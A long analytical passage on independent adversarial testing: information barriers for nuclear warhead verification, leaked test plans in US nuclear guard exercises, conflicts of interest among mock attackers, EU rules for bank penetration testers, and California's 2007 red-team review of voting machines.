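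Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first to pair a nuclear-armed state with one that has no nuclear weapons. Their researchers designed an information barrier and tested it on a mock bomb called Odin, which contained radioactive cobalt and sodium instead of plutonium so that the Norwegians could take part fully without seeing anything secret. A second prototype compared the proportions of two plutonium isotopes. The partners published the software and circuit diagrams, so anyone can look for flaws, but neither Yan and Glaser nor Kütt and Glaser report an attack by a funded team working to a deadline.

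Kütt and Glaser took simplicity much further. Their barrier runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in current processors. They argue that such a simple chip has little room for hidden functions, and that nobody in the 1970s would have sabotaged it to defeat a device that did not yet exist. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so its correct design is unusually well known.

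The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical count rate, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. For each band, it squares the difference between the measured count and the template count, then divides by the template count. The sum of the 12 results is a chi-squared score:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in band i and Tᵢ is the template's. An item fails if its score is too high. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. They chose the pass mark of 100 arbitrarily. In a treaty, the two states would have to negotiate it, because a strict mark would reject some genuine warheads that differ because of age or manufacture, and a lenient one would make cheating easier.

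The builders ran these tests to measure performance, and nobody tried to corrupt the computer. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) objects that old computers only reduce the authentication problem, because someone still has to check their stored software. The argument from age also depends on the chip being old, but a company still manufactures the processor, and a state could put a new chip in an old casing. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine chips with X-ray microscopy or to confirm their age directly. A breaker could test that plan by mixing altered chips with genuine ones and asking the examiners to identify the altered ones.

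Vavrek and colleagues tried to corrupt their own demonstration detector, which had no information barrier. They wanted to know whether an inspector could detect tampering by testing the device at settings the host doesn't know. Before the host receives the device, the inspector runs it at many random settings and records the outputs. After the host returns it, the inspector repeats the same settings and compares the two sets of outputs.

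The team wrote two malicious changes to the software. One inflated the radiation count only during the hour of the planned inspection, and the other adjusted the count to hide missing or added material. The examination raised an alarm in 38 of 100 measurements for the first change and 70 of 100 for the second. A single alarm would have been enough to expose either change. The untampered detector produced one false alarm. In the second experiment, the team had to double the alarm threshold, probably because the detector's response drifted.

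The result covers only these two changes, which the inventors of the test wrote themselves. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their examination, which used a caesium source, would have missed a change that acted only in the presence of uranium or plutonium. They also expect the method to be less useful for information barriers, whose output is often only one to six bits, leaving little to compare. Outside attackers might have tried something the inventors had not thought of. A sensible place to look for them is the kind of workshop where Glaser (2018) presented the warhead problem in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, which was for researchers who attack and defend hardware.

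### Joint design and random selection

If the host builds the device, the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass, and if the inspector builds it, the host may suspect a hidden transmitter. Joint design, as in the British-Norwegian project, lets both sides agree on every part and read every line of code. It works best with simple devices, because each side has to understand all of it.

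Joint design makes hostile testing harder in two ways. The host knows the device as well as the inspector does and can practice attacks on its own copies, so a tester needs the full design drawings to imitate the host. Specialists from both governments also helped build the device, so an independent tester has to come from outside both design teams.

Even if both sides trust the design, a particular copy of the device may not match it. They can make many copies and choose at random which to use and which each side will take apart. The inspector looks for hidden switches and the host looks for transmitters. Neither knows beforehand which copy will measure the warhead.

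Suppose there are 20 copies, the host has secretly altered 4, and the inspector takes 5 for destructive examination. The chance that all 5 are unaltered is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16, or about 0.28, so the inspector has about a 72% chance of taking at least one altered copy. If the host has altered only one copy, the chance is 5/20, or 25%.

The seemingly safer option of altering a single copy helps the host only if that copy is used to measure the warhead. The table is based on the inspector picking the copy for the measurement at random from the remaining 15.

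| Altered copies | Chance that the inspector examines at least one | Chance that the inspector examines none and then measures with an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 45% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 60% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 72% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 81% | 6.5% |

The host's chance of cheating successfully never exceeds 8%, however many copies it alters, and to reach 8% it must accept a 60% risk of discovery. This is strong protection for a scheme that needs only five devices, but it depends on the draw being fair, the host having no access to the chosen copy afterwards, and the examiners recognising any altered copy they inspect.

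Examiners may well fail to recognise an altered copy. If they recognise one only one time in ten, the 72% in the example falls to about 10%. If they never do, they would find nothing even by dismantling all 20 copies. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that an attacker can manipulate hardware below the level of a single transistor, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* adds that nobody can yet completely inspect modern chips. An alteration made at the chip factory could also be in every copy. The inspector would then be certain to examine an altered copy but would have no clean one to compare it with.

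Random selection catches tampering only if the examiners can recognize an altered copy, so they need to be tested as well as the device. An adversarial tester could alter some copies, mix them with clean ones and count how many the examiners find. Sponsors of the Los Alamos seal studies rarely paid for blind trials of this kind, but the chance of catching tampering through random selection depends on the result.

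### Proving that nothing is hidden

Writers on AI verification cite a review of the nuclear work for the claim that there is no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. The source is probably Yan and Glaser's review, although its conference version does not contain the sentence. In that version, Yan and Glaser make the more limited point that both sides need to be sure there are no hidden functions and that their doubts are a serious obstacle to using information barriers.

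Other work supports the stronger claim. Kütt and Glaser write that builders have found it hard to show that a device has no hidden switches or leaks, and Vavrek and colleagues call authentication an open problem. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that a barrier shifts the problem from the warhead to the electronics, which could leak secrets or clear fake warheads. The claim seems to describe the field fairly, but it doesn't mean that every device has a serious flaw or that proof is impossible in principle. Engineers can already prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, though such a proof doesn't cover the chip that runs the program or an attack that the specification left out.

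A red team therefore cannot prove that a barrier is secure. It can find the easiest attack that works, compare rival designs, and check whether a repair has made the attack harder. If it finds no attack, both states learn only that this team failed with the resources it had.

That knowledge is worth more to the inspector than to the host. Suppose a host alters one copy in each new batch of 20 and faces a 25% chance of discovery each time. Over ten inspections, the inspector has a 94% chance of catching the host at least once, so an imperfect check can still deter cheating. Repetition doesn't help the host in this way, because each inspection is another chance for the warhead design to leak, and a design that leaks once is no longer secret.

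Some physicists have responded by trying to keep secrets out of the electronics. In a Princeton scheme that Yan and Glaser describe, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. Neutrons passing through a genuine warhead add the positive image, which cancels the negative, so the inspector sees a blank result and learns nothing about the design. A fake would leave a visible difference. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, propose scrambling the measurement physically instead of relying on electronics or software to protect it.

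*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* describes a working device built from analogue circuits, with no digital logic. It counts neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, and it distinguished a depleted-uranium fake from a highly enriched uranium object with high confidence. Some designers of AI verification systems likewise try to avoid chips that both sides have to trust. These approaches give the breaker fewer places to look for flaws, but they still need testing. In the Princeton scheme, for example, a breaker could play a host who loads the detectors dishonestly.

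### Johnston's warning

Johnston, whose team had defeated every seal it tried, doubted that information barriers would do better. He and Warner warned in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that any barrier that reached the field would probably be little more than "security theater", measures that look protective but would hardly hinder a real attacker. They thought engineers could make a barrier reliable and keep it from leaking information, but they were much less sure that anyone could make its results believable to inspectors if the inspected state built, controlled and operated it.

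Johnston and Warner also thought that designers were worrying about the wrong attacks. Work on making results believable had concentrated on software integrity, encryption and hidden switches, none of which they considered an attacker's most likely route. Designers also relied on secure containers for the equipment, which Johnston and Warner thought might reflect the old confusion between guarding one's own material and inspecting someone else's.

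To support the warning, they used a list of 25 signs of security theatre. One is that nobody with a hacker's outlook has closely examined the device, and another is that assessors arrive only when development is almost complete. They judged that 17 of the signs, or 68%, applied or were likely to apply to work on information barriers. Seals scored 64%, and the rule that two people must be present for sensitive nuclear work scored 24%.

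These scores are weaker evidence than the team's record with seals. Johnston and Warner did the scoring themselves, gave every sign equal weight and scored some work that had not yet been done. They admit that others might score differently, and they describe no attack on an actual barrier. But the sign about missing attackers matches the histories of the main programmes, which mention designers, audiences and test objects but nobody who tried to defeat the devices.

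Designers have responded to the warning more through their work than in direct debate. Kütt and Glaser do not cite it, but they concede its central point, that no viable barrier exists. Their use of an old computer only partly answers the charge of needless complexity, because it deals mainly with hidden switches and software, the attacks that Johnston and Warner thought less likely.

Vavrek and colleagues come closer to the critics' view. They assume that a host can get past most seals, locks and passwords undetected, and they aim to make cheating too difficult or expensive rather than impossible. Johnston and Warner also regard security as a matter of degree, but they would still object to the order of work, because they want assessors involved early and repeatedly. They also do not want a device's developers to decide whether to adopt it. Giving the British-Norwegian barrier or the Apple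 IIe to an outside team would be an easy way to start, because the designs are already public and the test objects contain no secrets.

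## Who may play the attacker: nuclear guard exercises and bank tests

An outside team gives useful evidence only if it tries hard to win and nobody passes its plans to the defenders. Tests of people and computer networks show what happens when either condition fails. Guards at US nuclear sites fight mock battles against colleagues who play terrorists, and European banks have hackers attack their live systems. In both fields the organisation under test can supply the attackers itself, and lawmakers have written rules about this.

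### Guards who had seen the plan

Y-12, a US Department of Energy (DOE) site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. In 2003 its guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut Services. A live exercise cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated attacks by computer and staged only some of them to check the simulations. On 26 June 2003 it staged four. The simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, for help.

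According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two guards who took part had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this affected what they did or told others. The inspectors watched the simulations and saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. The inspectors called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them. Y-12 had wanted realistic data for its security plan, and anyone who believed the results would have concluded that the two predicted weaknesses did not exist.

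The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been leaking test plans since the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors. Guards learned which building and wall the attackers would approach, their target, and whether they would start with a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly had about three weeks to prepare, knowing the target and the number of attackers. Interviewees also described managers replacing weaker guards with stronger ones, and guards tampering with the sensors that register simulated gunshots.

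The evidence for this longer history is weaker than the evidence for the 2003 leak. The inspectors found the testimony credible but had no documents to confirm or refute it. Two Wackenhut employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. They said that training focused on the site's most vulnerable points, which were also the most likely targets, so a guard could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. Their account might explain why training matched the test, but not how guards could have known the number of attackers.

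Wackenhut had also helped plan the exercises in which its own guards were the defenders. The inspector general asked the department to consider whether one contractor should do both, and to add safeguards against leaks. The responsible officials agreed.

Nine years later, Y-12 had another leak, this time of a written test of the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) recounts that the department inspected the guard force after a security breach in July 2012. The government emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company, the renamed Wackenhut. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid", according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The email did not specifically say to keep the test secret, and supervisors said they had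 not noticed the heading that identified the document as a test key. Oak Ridge Today reports that the inspector general did not believe them, and that the department had to postpone and rewrite the test.

### Wackenhut on both sides

Since 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has held mock attacks at the civilian nuclear plants it regulates. In the 1990s the attackers were police officers or guards, sometimes from the plant being tested. The NRC reviewed these exercises after the attacks of September 2001 and found that the mock attackers did not always perform like a credible, well-trained force. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also recommended using attackers trained in terrorist tactics.

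In December 2003 the commissioners decided that the industry should recruit and train the attackers to NRC standards. The official who drafted the options expected plants to lend guards for two or three years at a time. Instead, in June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, hired the Wackenhut Corporation, the parent of Y-12's guard contractor, for the job. Wackenhut guarded about half the country's nuclear power plants. POGO, a watchdog group, wrote to the NRC's chairman that the arrangement was a "blatant conflict of interest".

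Critics feared that Wackenhut's attackers would go easy on Wackenhut's guards. An NRC director also wondered whether the attackers would be more aggressive at plants guarded by competitors, which could make Wackenhut's guards look better by comparison.

*NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, includes the industry's defence. Wackenhut officials pointed out that the NRC controlled and judged the exercises, and added that any security company would have faced the same suspicion. The manager of the attack force said a poor performance could endanger the contract. One commissioner noted that the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers, had been worse.

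The commissioner had a point, but the contract gave Wackenhut good reason to meet the NRC's minimum standard and little reason to exceed it. Wackenhut's client represented the owners of the plants being tested and could end the contract on ten days' notice if the attackers fell short of the NRC's standards. Before the decision, industry representatives had opposed a single standing attack force because it might become more capable than the threat that plants had to be able to repel.

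To reduce the conflict, NEI made three commitments:

- The manager of the attack force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, separately from the head of its nuclear guards.
- Attackers would come from all nuclear sites, including those that competitors guarded.
- No attacker would take part in an exercise at his or her home plant.

NEI could check the last two against the team's roster, but it had to take the chief executive's word for the first. The commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The inspector general considered them reasonable but concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between the attackers and the guards. In March 2006 the manager of the attack force moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

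The commissioners had chosen without a full list of options. In June 2003 the DOE had offered in writing to supply attackers, but NRC staff left the offer out of their options paper. The inspector general thought they should have included it. The DOE would probably have hired Wackenhut Services, the company whose guards saw the Y-12 simulations that month, although that subsidiary guarded no power plants.

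GAO reported in March 2006 that, at an exercise its auditors watched, a lapse in protecting the attack plan might have helped the guards perform better. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* also cites a GAO finding that guards could tell to within minutes when an attack would begin. The NRC's inspector general saw no irregularities at the three exercises its staff attended, but learned that an employee on loan to NEI might have tipped off a plant about the date of an exercise.

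### From mitigation to owner-led drills

Congress addressed the conflict in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The provision, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires security evaluations with mock attacks at least every three years. The NRC must "mitigate any potential conflict of interest" that could influence the results, but it judges what mitigation is necessary and appropriate. A company may therefore supply both the attackers and the guards if the NRC is satisfied with the precautions.

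In a background paper from early 2026, NRC staff describe two attack forces. NEI manages one, and the plant operators Entergy and NextEra manage the other. Since 2019 other operators have been able to set up their own with NRC staff approval. The paper does not name the company that staffs NEI's force. It lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: an independent attack force, standardised equipment for registering hits, and attack scenarios that the NRC writes with little input from the plant. Military special operations advisers also help oversee the attackers.

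In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a plan to phase out NRC-led drills, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will lead the drills from 2028, or later by some accounts, and the NRC will observe. Until then, owners will have more say in planning the attacks. An NRC official told Nuclear News that this would make the exercises more realistic, because owners know their plants better than the agency does. The agency will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective", which he said had encouraged a win-or-lose mentality.

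Gardner's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* reports that Edwin Lyman, a physicist and longtime critic of the NRC, doubts that the new programme will comply with the 2005 law. The NRC replied that shifting from pass-or-fail tests to training significantly reduces concern about conflicts of interest.

The NRC's reply is partly convincing, because guards have less reason to cheat in an exercise that nobody grades. But an outsider also learns less from an ungraded exercise about whether the guards could stop an attack, and the attackers get no extra reason to try hard. None of the three safeguards applied to the owner-led exercises that the NRC was already observing before the vote. The same staff paper reports that guards still sometimes lost the NRC-led exercises despite many earlier inspections, so those exercises were still revealing weaknesses.

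### Holding back and knowing too much

A defender can win a test undeservedly because the attacker doesn't want to win or because the plan has leaked to the defender. The watchdogs' reports contain much more evidence of leaks. Inspectors confirmed that guards at Y-12 had seen the plan, but the inspectors did not accuse the attackers of holding back. Critics feared that the attackers would hold back at the power plants, but the lapses the two watchdogs describe concern information about the plan or the date.

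This imbalance may partly reflect how hard it is to detect an attacker who holds back. NRC inspectors can notice a leak because they know how long a guard should take to reach each position after an alarm, and a guard who arrives too early stands out. A half-hearted attack, however, may look the same as an honest failure. One check would be to compare how often Wackenhut's attackers beat Wackenhut guards with how often they beat other companies' guards, but the NRC's inspector general gives no such figures.

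The two problems also need different remedies. Even the best attackers would not have made the 2003 exercise at Y-12 reliable, because the guards had already seen all four attacks. Keeping the attacks secret does not help if the attacker avoids the weakest point to spare a colleague embarrassment. A company that supplies both sides creates both risks, because it has a motive to go easy and its employees on the two sides can talk to each other.

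A seal can't become more alert for a test, as a guard can, but a builder who knows the planned attacks could strengthen the test samples against those attacks alone. For this reason, some proposed testbeds for AI hardware would withhold test plans from the builder.

### Europe's rules for attacking banks

In a threat-led penetration test, hackers imitate the criminals or foreign agents most likely to target a particular institution. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022 requires financial institutions that the authorities select to undergo such tests on their live systems at least every three years. It has separate rules for the hackers, known as testers, and for the specialists who research likely attackers, known as threat intelligence providers.

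The European Central Bank directly supervises significant banks, broadly the largest ones, and these may use only external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff if the authority approves. The authority must first check that they have enough resources and have avoided conflicts of interest. Even then, every third test must use external testers. At the minimum rate of one test every three years, nine years could pass between external tests, although the authority can demand more frequent testing.

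The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets detailed technical standards, closes some loopholes. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, and so do testers from an IT company in the same corporate group. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the institution or its group's IT company for the past year.

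The threat intelligence provider must always be external. Otherwise, an institution that used its own staff as testers could both design the attacks and carry them out. The provider proposes attack scenarios, and the institution's control team, a small group that manages the test, selects at least three. The institution still has some influence, because it selects the scenarios and pays the provider.

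The institution needs the authority's approval for its initial plans and the membership of the control team, and then for the scope of the test, the threat intelligence report and the testers' attack plan. The authority can also block the hiring of external testers or a threat intelligence provider that fails to meet the requirements. Afterwards it issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, but this does not certify that the bank is secure.

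The staff who defend the network must not know that a test is planned or under way, because they would be more alert than usual. Only the control team, senior management, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test, and they use a code name where possible. If a defender notices the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the authority must validate.

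The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. If testers get stuck, the control team can give them information or access, which the standards call a "leg-up". This help partly compensates for the testers' limited time, since a real attacker might have years, and it lets them test what is behind a strong outer defence.

### Managing a conflict or prohibiting it

The United States manages the attackers' conflict of interest, and the EU prohibits part of it for its most important banks.

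| | US exercises led by the NRC | EU tests with internal testers | EU tests of significant banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | A force that the industry manages | The institution's staff, alone or with outsiders | External testers |
| Who pays the attackers | The industry | The institution | The bank |
| Who chooses the scenarios | The NRC | The institution, from an outsider's proposals and with the authority's approval | The bank, from an outsider's proposals and with the authority's approval |
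| What the defenders may know | The date | Nothing | Nothing |

The difference in secrecy is partly practical. Armed guards protect a nuclear plant during the exercise, so a surprise attack could end in real gunfire. The NRC notifies plants about ten weeks ahead for safety and logistical reasons, and some plant staff see the attack plan to prepare the exercise. A bank can keep its defenders completely unaware because its testers face little risk of being shot.

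Managing a conflict of interest keeps people with inside knowledge available and usually costs less than banning internal testers. But it works only if someone can check the precautions and enforce them. Wackenhut's three commitments were inadequate because nobody could verify whom the manager reported to, and the NRC could not enforce any of the commitments. A ban is easier to enforce because the authority only has to establish who employs the testers.

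The European ban is also limited, because a significant bank still chooses and pays its external testers. They therefore lack financial independence, one of the three kinds of independence that IEEE distinguishes. Testers who hope for another contract may test too gently, as Johnston suspected some seal assessors of doing. The standards require at least five references from earlier assignments and a team leader with at least five years' experience. These requirements limit a bank's freedom to choose weak testers, but they don't prevent a competent team from holding back.

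A ban also requires enough qualified outsiders. In exceptional cases, the EU lets institutions use external testers who fall short of its standards, provided that the institutions take steps to reduce the added risk. In the United States, NRC staff recognised that only a few security companies had the necessary experience at nuclear plants. For verification hardware, a ban would also have to cover other laboratories of the builder's government, which would leave even fewer testers.

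## Voting machines that passed certification and failed independent attack

In 2007 California asked university teams to break into three voting systems that had passed laboratory testing, and they succeeded with all three. American voting machine makers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their products, and could keep the reports confidential. A large European bank also pays the hackers who test its security, but a public authority approves their plan.

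Voting machines must meet much the same requirements as verification hardware. Losing candidates have to accept a total from equipment that other people built, programmed and stored. The equipment must also keep each ballot secret, much as an information barrier must give a result without revealing a warhead's design.

### Laboratories that vendors paid

The national association of state election directors originally ran certification on a volunteer basis, according to Scoop's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 gave the task to a new federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). States could choose whether to take part, but more than 40 required federal certification before using a machine.

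The laboratories did conformity testing, checking software, equipment and documentation against federal standards. The 2002 act did not explicitly require anyone to attempt an attack, as Senator Warner's office (2023) later pointed out. Vendors treated their software as a trade secret and often invoked confidentiality when outsiders asked to examine a certified system. Voters could therefore learn that a machine had passed but not how hard the laboratory had looked for faults.

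The laboratory Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. In January 2007, the New York Times reported that federal officials had temporarily barred it from approving new machines. The officials had found that Ciber neglected its own quality controls and lacked records showing that it ran every required test (Drew, 2007, *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*).

Ciber never had interim accreditation, though people sometimes say it lost it. The Election Assistance Commission's *Interim Accreditation* page lists two laboratories, SysTest and Wyle, that received it under a stopgap programme adopted in July 2006. Ciber applied, but the commissioners ended its application in June 2007 because it had not told them about changes in key staff, according to Election Updates (2007), a blog at Caltech. Ciber had already corrected many of its earlier failings. A year later,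 NIST (2008), the federal standards institute, recommended it for full accreditation, which it received.

Nothing in this record shows that Ciber went easy on vendors because they paid it. New York State, a buyer, signed a $3 million contract with Ciber in 2005 to test machines it was thinking of buying, and other analysts working for the state still criticised the company's test plans, Computerwoche reports. There is better evidence of a conflict of interest at SysTest. Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008) reports that the EAC raised concerns that year that SysTest had let a manufacturer play an inappropriate role in certifying its own systems. Federal officials decided to watch the laboratory's tests on site.

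### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen became California's secretary of state, the official in charge of elections, after defeating an incumbent she had criticized for certifying Diebold and Sequoia machines. *E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review* (Harmon 2007) describes that campaign and the dispute that followed. In 2007 Bowen hired the University of California to examine the state's voting systems. The Sacramento Bee put the cost at $1.8 million.

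The review covered three systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Each combined polling-place machines with office computers that prepared the ballots and added up the votes. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, which supplied one of the teams, 43 of California's 58 counties used these systems, and those counties had 9 million registered voters.

Two computer scientists led the work. Matt Bishop of the Davis campus ran the red teams and the accessibility review, and David Wagner of Berkeley ran the other two parts:

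- Source-code reviewers read the vendors' programs, looking for flaws.
- Red teams attacked the working equipment.
- Documentation reviewers studied the manuals, earlier laboratory reports and the results of state tests.
- Accessibility reviewers checked whether voters with disabilities, or voters who needed another language, could use the machines.

Bowen's office planned to mix voting specialists with security experts who had never worked on voting machines, to get "a fresh look" (California Secretary of State, 2007). Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, counts 42 researchers from around the country. He led the group that read Sequoia's software, more than 800,000 lines, in less than two months. The group spent its first week waiting for the code, then worked in a small windowless room at Berkeley with an alarm, a safe and computers cut off from any outside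 network. The red teams had the voting machines in a separate secure room in Sacramento.

The red teams' rules allowed for attacks by insiders, who could physically reach every part of the system, and by outsiders, such as voters and poll workers, who had restricted access. Both were assumed to know every detail of the system, including its source code. Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, adds that the teams were to make no assumptions about procedures that might compensate for a weak machine.

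Time was the main constraint. The team attacking Sequoia's system worked from 12 June to 10 July. State law required Bowen to decide by 3 August, six months before the presidential primary, and she called the short testing time her greatest regret. The published flaws are therefore a minimum. The team that attacked both Diebold and Hart believed it was close to finding several more problems when it had to stop and write its reports, according to Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog.

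### What the teams found

All three systems failed. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* lists the reviewers' main conclusions. The Diebold reviewers found a fragile design that did not meet the requirements for a security-critical system. The Hart reviewers expected that one person could carry out many of the attacks in the field, without much effort or long access to the equipment. The Sequoia reviewers judged that an attacker could get around virtually every important security mechanism in the software, and they found no case in which encryption achieved its apparent purpose.

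In each system, malicious software could spread from one machine to the others in the county. The Diebold and Hart systems also protected ballot secrecy poorly, because their stored records could help someone work out the order in which people had voted.

The red teams confirmed that these weaknesses could be exploited. In *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues report that they bypassed both the physical and software protections. They replaced a voting machine's software with a version that counted correctly during the official pre-election test and incorrectly during the election. They also found no way for officials to tell which version a machine was running.

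Blaze was struck by how ordinary most of the flaws were. His team found elementary programming and design errors, and he could not explain how any of the systems had passed certification.

The results do not rank the vendors. The same people attacked the Diebold and Hart systems. Hall, who worked on the documentation review, had warned that testers learn from each exercise, which makes it hard to run a series consistently.

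On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew her approval of all three systems and reapproved them with new security conditions. She limited how many Diebold and Sequoia touch-screen machines counties could use. Hart faced no such limit and had less stringent audits, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Bowen also withdrew approval from a fourth system, InkaVote Plus, whose maker, ES&S, had not submitted it in time. The state then arranged separate tests of InkaVote Plus, including a six-day attack by a commercial laboratory in October, and Bowen approved it with conditions in January 2008.

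### Ohio repeats the exercise

Later in 2007, Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar study, EVEREST, which cost $1.9 million in federal money. The academic teams worked from 1 October to 7 December, according to the Ohio Secretary of State's *EVEREST* (2007). They examined systems from ES&S, Hart and Premier (formerly Diebold). Butler, Enck and colleagues, in *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems*, again found critical flaws that attackers could exploit in practice.

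EVEREST only partly replicates California's review, because Blaze and Vigna led teams in both states and some of the equipment was the same. But it added new researchers and a vendor that California's main review had not covered. Ohio had a corporate team assess security in parallel. The state also examined internal controls that might reduce the risk, which California had deliberately left out. GantNews reports that the academics worked as subcontractors to SysTest, a laboratory from the certification system.

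### Was the test unrealistic?

Vendors and county officials criticized the California review at a public hearing on 30 July 2007. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) compared it to testing a bank vault after removing the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm. Nobody had acted as defenders during the test, and the machines had not been prepared and sealed as they would be in a county. Sequoia wanted the red team to attack a simulated county with all its usual safeguards.

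Hart InterCivic (2007) also objected to "unfettered access in a laboratory setting". Its chief technology officer pointed out that an attacker would have to change three stored copies of each vote and the paper record. Stephen Weir, who headed the county election officials' association, said the review was more about headlines than definitive science.

Rubin (2007), in *Debunking the "laboratory" defense*, replied that it made no difference where the weaknesses were demonstrated, because most were well known and engineers already knew how to avoid them. Blaze argued that the red teams succeeded because the built-in protections did not work, not because the teams cheated.

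The complaint about access to source code fails because Vigna and colleagues did not need the code for any of their attacks. They could extract the software from a machine and analyse that. Sequoia itself agreed that the attackers should know the system. The complaint about weeks of access to the machines is also weak. As with the Los Alamos seals, an attacker can spend a long time developing an attack on one copy and then need only a short time with the real target to carry it out.

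Sequoia also relied too heavily on seals, such as adhesive tapes, which it claimed nobody could remove undetected. Sequoia's own representatives had set up the seals on the test machines, yet the red team bypassed them as easily as the Los Alamos team had defeated adhesive tapes.

The vendors had a better case on checks that do not rely on the machine's own software. In parallel testing, officials hold a mock election on some of the machines during the real one, with those machines in their normal mode, so that malicious software cannot detect the test by looking for a test mode. California already required this. Sequoia also argued that paper records and audits would prevent or expose every attack. The investigators agreed that manually checking the paper records would help against some attacks, but an audit cannot detect a false vote if the machine prints the same false vote and the voter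 doesn't notice. Sequoia said that most voters would check the printout, and the red team suspected that many would not, but neither offered any measurements.

The vendors were also right that the review did not estimate how likely an attack was to succeed in a real election. Bowen had asked what the machines could withstand on their own. A county needs to know this before it can decide how much to rely on guards, seals and audits, and Bowen applied the findings this way when she let most of the machines stay in service under stricter procedures.

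A treaty inspector would have even less reason to accept the vendors' objection, because the inspected state would control safeguards like Sequoia's warehouse cameras and the laws against tampering.

### How much of the difference was independence?

Consultants had examined Sequoia's system for Alameda County, California, less than a year before the university teams did. Their study helps to distinguish the effect of independence from other explanations, although the three examinations in this table may not have covered exactly the same version of the system.

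| Examination of Sequoia's system | Who commissioned it | Task | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal certification | The vendor | Check it against federal standards | Passed |
| Alameda County, 2006 | The county, which had already selected it | Find weaknesses and propose countermeasures | Secure, with countermeasures |
| California, 2007 | The state | Defeat it | Defeated |

The consultants, Pacific Design Engineering, called the system "inherently secure". They had noticed several of the weaknesses that the university teams later criticised, including fixed encryption keys, but considered them low risk because the county could deal with them through procedures. The county, rather than Sequoia, had commissioned the study, but it had chosen the machines and planned to use them, so it too had something to lose from a bad result.

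The laboratories and the university teams also had different tasks. Sequoia defended its fixed encryption keys by saying that the federal standards allowed them. Even a completely independent laboratory would have passed those keys if it had tested only for conformity. But the standards don't explain every missed flaw. Vigna and colleagues found a built-in command interpreter that appeared to violate the 2002 standards, yet the machines had been certified. It is unknown whether the laboratory lacked skill or time, or was reluctant to upset a client.

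Greater skill probably explains less of the university teams' success than their credentials suggest, since Blaze found the flaws easy to discover. The certification laboratories also examined the software and equipment, so the university teams were not alone in having access. The university teams did have a large budget and a sponsor, Bowen, who wanted them to look for problems. She had campaigned against the certification of some of these machines, so a bad result suited her politically. That is a reason to check the findings carefully, but the vendors mostly disputed whether the attacks would work in a real election, not whether they had worked in the test.

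The comparison therefore gives strong evidence that a conformity test cannot replace an attack, and weaker evidence that the vendors' money corrupted the laboratories. Payment probably mattered mostly because it affected which test the laboratories ran. A vendor that needs a certificate has no reason to buy a harder test than the rules require, just as Wackenhut had little reason to exceed the NRC's minimum standard. Neither California nor Ohio isolated the effect of payment, which would have required two equally skilled teams with the same instructions, access and budget, one working for the vendor and the other for the state.

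### Penetration tests under today's federal rules

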